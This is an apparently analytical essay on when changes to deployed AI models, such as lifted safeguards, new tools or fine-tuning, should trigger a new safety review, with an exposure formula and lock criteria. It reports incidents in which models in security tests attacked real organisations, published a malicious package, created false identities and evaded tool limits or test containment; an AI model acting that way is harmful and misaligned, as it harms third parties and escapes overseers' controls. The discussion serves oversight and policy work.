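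Its argument rests on plausible scenarios, not measurements of a deployed model, and developers have a simpler way to limit the problem. A host could collect a month of lessons, apply them to a copy, test the copy and then release it. This would bring back discrete versions, but the model would learn more slowly. It would be much harder to do if each customer had a separate model that learned from their work, because the host would have thousands of models to test.

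### What each trigger misses, and who would notice

When Fable 5's biology blocks were loosened in August, only a trigger based on permission would have required a new review. The change needed little or no new training of the main model, so a compute trigger would not have applied. A test of the model with its safeguards off would have given the same score before and after the change. A six-month deadline counted from the June launch would have fallen in December, after Anthropic had released two newer versions.

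A permission trigger would not lead to a new review of the open-weight model that the company fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, because the developer had already given everyone permission to fine-tune it. A capability trigger could lead to one, but only if somebody tested the company's version.

| Trigger | What it misses | Who would notice the change |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used | Cheap fine-tuning, new tools, scaffolds and lifted safeguards | Whoever did the training |
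| Date | Anything that happens and does its harm before the next review | Anyone, since the deadline is known in advance |
| Measured capability | Skills that the tests don't bring out, and versions that nobody tests | Evaluators, if they keep testing |
| Change of permission | New methods that work within the existing permissions, and changes by outsiders | The host, and often its users |

A host knows when it lifts a safeguard, adds its own tool or fine-tunes a model for a customer. A customer's scaffold runs on the customer's computers, so the host may see only signs of it in the pattern of requests. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't see any of these changes unless someone publishes the results. The European Commission's Code suggests that providers watch software repositories, public forums and known malware, which would help them find popular modifications but not private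 ones.

The Code also requires providers to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. These evaluators could find a capability that the provider had missed or preferred not to look for. Outside exceptional cases, the provider can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. This is probably the Code's best protection against a provider that decides too readily that nothing material has changed.

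Regulators mostly learn of a change from the provider, which must share an updated Model Report within five business days of approving it. A provider that suspects its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, must report it within five days. The European Commission can also examine a model itself, because the AI Act lets it request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission wrote a regulation in 2026 to make this procedure more certain.

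Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers, though it seems likely to do so sparingly at first. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expected these to intensify after August. Such discussions may reveal changes that a company was unsure whether to report, but they are unlikely to reach the many people who modify models without being providers.

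## Reviewing the platform or reviewing the configuration

To decide whether a change needs a new review, someone has to know what the first review covered. This was unclear for a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that a model was unable to work secretly against its developers. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its scaffolds, memory, tools and guardrails. They therefore couldn't tell whether the safety case would still cover a version with long-term memory.

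### The case for reviewing the platform

A platform review measures what the weights can do with good tools, a large computing budget and no safeguards. Its findings stay useful when the safeguards fail. Suppose reviewers find that a model can help an expert design a dangerous virus, and the developer adds a classifier to block such requests. The finding still holds if the developer later loosens the classifier, a user gets past it or a thief copies the weights. Reviewers who had tested only the public chat app would know little about what the model could do in these situations.

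One platform review can also serve every product built on the same weights, and the developer can't improve the result by adding a filter just before the test. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a similar rule for classifying AI systems by the harm they could do. If that harm is severe or irreversible, the system counts as high-consequence, and adding a safeguard does not lower the classification.

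The drawback is that a platform review can restrict a model because of uses that nobody is offering. A bank might use the same hosted model only to read invoices, with biology questions blocked. A rule based on the platform alone would treat the invoice reader as a virus-design tool, much as missile controls ignore the short radio link that limits a survey drone's range. The rule is easier to defend for drones, because the seller can't recover a drone sold abroad, whereas the host can cut off the bank's access in minutes.

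Platform findings also go out of date as scaffolds improve and computing gets cheaper, though more slowly than findings about a configuration.

### The case for reviewing the configuration

Users always interact with a particular configuration of a model, and two configurations of the same model can behave very differently. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two medical assistants with identical weights. When asked about a drug interaction, one answers immediately, while the other has a scaffold that makes it first ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. Testing the weights alone can't reveal this difference.

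Reviewers also can't predict a configuration's behaviour by adding up the known effects of its parts. Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three leading models the same instructions to help users check their answers. One model's score on this behaviour rose to the maximum, while another's did not change. The study measured how well models served their users, not how dangerous they were, but the effect of tools and scaffolds on dangerous skills also varies between models.

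*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) examined small-business deployments and found that one configuration decision mattered far more than the choice of model. It notes that a supplier's tests describe each task precisely, whereas a business may describe the job to its AI agent in a single sentence.

Configuration review also gives developers a reason to build good safeguards. If reviewers ignored every lock, a developer that spent a year improving its classifier would get the same verdict as one with no classifier. The developer might also have to withhold a model that was safe in the form it planned to sell, which would hurt users.

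Even guidance written for configuration review considers what could happen without the safeguards. Singapore AISI tells evaluators to reproduce the real product's tools, memory and filters, but also to ask what risks would emerge if the guardrails failed. Evaluators need some knowledge of the platform to answer that.

### How configurations multiply

Suppose a developer sells a model with three computing budgets and six permissions that the developer can turn on or off for each customer. The table shows how the number of possible configurations grows in this example.

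| Setting | Choices | Configurations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Web access | On or off | 2 |
| Running code | On or off | 4 |
| Long-term memory | On or off | 8 |
| Fine-tuning by the customer | On or off | 16 |
| Cybersecurity work | Allowed or blocked | 32 |
| Advanced biology work | Allowed or blocked | 64 |
| Computing budget per task | 1 million, 10 million or 100 million tokens | 192 |

There are 2⁶ × 3 = 192 configurations. At two days each, one team would need 384 days to test them all, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. A seventh permission would double the number of configurations. The actual number is already higher than 192, because every customer who fine-tunes the model on different data creates another version.

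Testing only configurations with at most two permissions on would leave 66 to test, but it would miss an attack that needs web access, code and memory together. Reviewers could instead turn on every permission and use the largest budget. If extra permissions never made a model less capable, the result would be an upper bound for the other 191 configurations. This is often a fair assumption because a model can ignore a tool it doesn't need, but some models do worse in a more elaborate scaffold. Reviewers should therefore try several strong configurations and take the best result, which amounts to a platform review.

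A configuration can also change while the model's name stays the same. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months and collected 69,600 responses. Each response included a code that OpenAI used to identify the computing set-up behind it. They found between 37 and 223 different codes for each name, even for names that included a date and were supposed to refer to a fixed version.

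A new code doesn't prove that the model's behavior changed, because OpenAI may only have moved the request to other hardware. But an outsider can't tell a harmless change from an important one. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o too agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested it a week earlier couldn't know whether their results still applied.

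### Tests with an open internet connection

A developer can also be wrong about its own configuration. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In September, it added a fourth incident, from January. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find hidden text. The model was told in each prompt that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

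An outside company had built the tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic searched its records in July. Anthropic had run the models without their usual cyber safeguards to measure their underlying capability. It noted that this is safe only if the test is properly contained, which the evaluators wrongly believed it was.

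Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site where programmers get most Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The model then used a credential from one of those systems to get into a security company's systems.

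Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, but withdrew that description in September after a longer investigation. It concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued the task recklessly. The open connection made the attacks possible, but a more careful model would have stopped.

Anthropic found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, so the public configuration was much safer than the one in the tests. But the classifiers reacted to the opening instructions alone. A review of Fable 5 as supplied would therefore have ended before the model acted, and reviewers would have learned nothing about its recklessness.

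Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that configuration before every evaluation and to have the model look for holes in it under close supervision. It also wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The first wording still makes sense if someone has left the connection open.

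An accurate record of the configuration would not have prevented every incident of this kind. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the cyber classifiers. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. One agent created false identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. Some prompts contained mistakes, but the evaluators knew the agents had internet access. They had not expected the agents to use it this way.

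Models can also change the configuration themselves. In the OpenAI incident that led Anthropic to search its records, the models escaped an initially closed test environment through a previously unknown software fault. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports a milder example, in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for opening web pages. A reviewer who relies on such a limit should check whether the model, as well as the user, can get around it.

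### A formula for exposure

The disagreement between the two approaches is largely about how much to trust the lock, meaning whatever keeps a user within the supplied configuration. A simple formula makes this explicit:

exposure = h × C + (1 − h) × P

Here h is the chance that the lock holds over a stated period, C is the harm possible in the supplied configuration, and P is the harm possible from the platform. A pure configuration review in effect sets h to 1, which makes the exposure C, and a pure platform review sets h to 0, which makes it P.

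Take one model that a developer could either host or publish, with harm measured on an arbitrary scale. All the numbers are invented.

| | Hosted | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the lock holds for a year (h) | 95% | 5% |
| Harm possible in the supplied configuration (C) | 2 | 2 |
| Harm possible from the platform (P) | 100 | 100 |
| Exposure if the lock holds, h × C | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Exposure if it fails, (1 − h) × P | 5.0 | 95.0 |
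| Total exposure | 6.9 | 95.1 |

Most of the hosted model's exposure comes from the 5% chance of failure. Raising h to 98% would cut the total to about 4, while halving the harm possible in the supplied configuration would cut it only to about 6. For the open-weight model, halving C would barely change the total, and h can't realistically rise much once people have their own copies. The developer would have to make the platform itself less dangerous, perhaps by removing hazardous material from its training data, or decide not to publish it.

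The formula can also show how good a lock has to be. If the highest acceptable exposure is T, the lock is good enough when

h ≥ (P − T) / (P − C)

With T at 10, the hosted model needs a lock that holds at least 92% of the time. If the next model could do ten times as much harm, its lock would need to hold at least 99.2% of the time. A developer that keeps the same classifier for each new generation of models therefore takes a growing risk, even if nobody gets better at evading it.

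### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a lock as either holding or failing completely, but many jailbreaks unlock only one task. Suppose the hosted model's lock has a 4% chance of letting through a single task with a harm of 10, and a 1% chance of failing completely. The exposure then falls from 6.9 to 3.3.

But the risk that a lock fails grows over time. A lock with a 99% chance of holding each month has only an 89% chance of holding for a year, which would raise the hosted model's exposure to about 13.

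An average can also hide the risk of many people succeeding at once. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model in a year and each has a 5% chance of success. If their chances are independent, about 50 will succeed every year. If they all depend on the same undiscovered jailbreak, nobody will succeed in 19 years out of 20, and all 1,000 will succeed in the remaining year. The average is 50 in both cases, but a government would need to prepare for them very differently.

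Srivastava warns about several of these problems with a similar formula, which multiplies the chance that a system fails, the chance that the failure causes harm, and the average severity of the harm. Srivastava says the formula is not a validated way to forecast losses, and that anyone who uses it must disclose shared causes of failure, rare but extreme losses, and routes to harm that nobody has observed. The security tests followed one such route, since no user was trying to misuse Claude against those organisations.

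The measured value of P is only a lower bound. If the platform could do three times as much harm as the tests showed, the hosted model's exposure would be 16.9. The formula also omits the model's benefits, so it can't be used to decide whether an exposure of 6.9 is worth accepting.

### A combined procedure

A combined review would start by estimating the most the platform could do. Evaluators would turn off refusals and classifiers, supply good tools and ample computing power, fine-tune the model where a plausible attacker could, and add a safety margin. They would treat the test as a dangerous configuration and contain it. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) argues that relaxing safeguards for a test creates additional risks, and proposes controls such as an independent verifier and a coordinated shutdown procedure.

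The reviewers would then decide which locks deserve credit. A lock would have to meet three conditions:

- Supplier control: only the supplier can open the lock, and users can't remove it.
- Binding to a verified user: the supplier knows who is receiving the unlock, and it doesn't work for anyone else.
- Tested resistance: skilled people have tried to get past the lock, and the reviewers know what tools and how much time they had and how far they got.

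If a lock failed any of these conditions, the reviewers would treat the function as switched on. The first two conditions resemble the rules on cryptographic activation. The third is stricter than the encryption guidance, which gives no test of how secure a lock has to be.

Test results can help estimate h. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) suggests measuring how much time safeguards add to a harmful project, then estimating how many people would still attempt it. Suppose 300 people would spend ten hours getting dangerous help from a model, but only 20 would spend 100 hours. A safeguard that raised the time from ten hours to 100 would deter about 93% of them. If someone then published a working jailbreak, the time might fall back to ten hours and the safeguard would deter almost nobody, so the estimate needs an expiry date.

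Srivastava proposes labelling each piece of evidence with an expiry date, the exact configuration it came from and the parts it depends on. If the developer replaced the classifier, the jailbreak tests would no longer count, but the ceiling would still be valid. If it retrained the main model, both would need checking. Most of this is standard practice in other fields, but Srivastava says nobody has yet tested whether the full method leads to better decisions.

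Finally, the reviewers would treat each unlock as a separate event and record who is getting which function, for how long, and whether the supplier can revoke it. They would also check what the user can already do, since lifting cyber safeguards is riskier when the user has web access and a budget of 100 million tokens. US officials did something similar in June, when they cleared a list of organisations to use Mythos 5.

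This would greatly reduce the work in the example with 192 configurations. If the developer offered only five of them, reviewers would need one estimate of the ceiling, at most six lock tests and five reviews of what customers receive.

### Three ways to supply a model

The procedure gives different results for a hosted model, an open-weight model and a service that lets customers fine-tune a model.

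| | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Fine-tuning service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Includes what a thief could do with the weights | Includes fine-tuning and new data, with a margin for as long as people use the model | Includes training on any data a customer could upload |
| Locks that can earn credit | Classifiers and access limits | None | Classifiers and access limits outside the trained weights |
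| Unlocks to review | Lifting a safeguard, adding a tool or raising the budget | Publishing the weights | Opening the service, then each training job |

A host can meet all three conditions, but reviewers should check that it does. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that unauthorised users had reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. A lock can therefore fail because the wrong person has an account, even if nobody fools the classifier.

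The reviewers also need to know that the host is still running what they approved. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest cryptographic attestation, in which special hardware signs a statement of the exact weights and settings used to produce each answer. If the host changed either, the statement would change too. This would be expensive and need the host's cooperation, but it would give outsiders better evidence than a model name.

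For an open-weight model, the decision depends almost entirely on the ceiling. Refusals and filters don't meet the condition of supplier control, because anyone can remove them from a private copy. Publishing the weights is the only unlock the developer can review, and it is permanent and applies to everyone. Another company may later host the model with good filters, and that could matter a lot to a hospital choosing a supplier, but it would do little to prevent misuse because an attacker could still download the original.

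A fine-tuning service is harder to review. The host keeps the weights and can leave a separate classifier running, so a review can count the classifier as a safeguard. It should not count refusals trained into the model, because the customer's data may weaken them. Each training job produces a new set of weights, and a busy service might run 5,000 jobs a month, too many for full reviews. The host could automatically test every new version for refusals and a few dangerous skills, and have people examine the versions that changed most. If 2% needed a closer look, that would be 100 reviews a month. The automatic tests would miss some latent capabilities, so the host should also limit who can use the service and keep the classifier on.

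### Where the comparison with encryption breaks down

The encryption rules depend on the maker knowing what it has locked. But an AI model may have latent capabilities that nobody knows about, so its developer can't be sure that the locks cover all of them. Anthropic explained in July that companies test models before release because they don't yet know what the models can do.

The locks also work differently. A firewall checks whether a licence key is valid, which has a definite answer, whereas a safeguard classifier judges what a request means and will sometimes be wrong. The classifier also can't isolate the dangerous skill, because an explanation of a software fault that is clear enough for someone to repair it may also show an attacker how to exploit it. And a model can often do more with a larger computing budget, whereas a firewall's encryption doesn't get stronger the longer it runs.

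Some of the rules for other equipment still work for AI models, but others need changes.

| Rule from export control or defence | Does it work for AI models? |
|---|---|
| Review the key separately from the locked product | Yes, if a host controls the unlock |
| Give no credit for a lock that the user can open | Yes |
| Tie each unlock to one customer | Yes, for hosted models |
| Ignore removable limits when measuring the maximum | Yes, but evaluators have to estimate the maximum by testing |
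| After a change, retest whatever depends on the changed part | Partly, because nobody can trace everything that depends on a model's weights |
| Exempt a product if its controlled function is securely locked | No, because it may have other dangerous functions that nobody has found |

Missile officials can calculate a drone's range from its fuel and weight, but nobody can calculate a language model's capabilities from its size and training data. Evaluators therefore need a safety margin that the range rule doesn't require. They also need evidence they can check. In arms-control disputes, Russia would not accept American assurances that software was missing when it couldn't verify this by inspection. A government that relies on a developer's lock should likewise be able to test it.

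Because the last rule in the table fails, reviewers need a plan for capabilities discovered after approval. Suppose a researcher finds that a hosted model approved in March can design a dangerous toxin, and that the biology classifier was never trained to recognise such requests. Every customer has had access to that skill since March, although the supplier never decided to unlock it. The reviewers should raise their estimate of the ceiling and treat the skill as switched on. The host can then block the skill for everyone while it trains and tests a better classifier. If the developer had published the weights instead, it could warn people about the skill but could not remove it from their copies.
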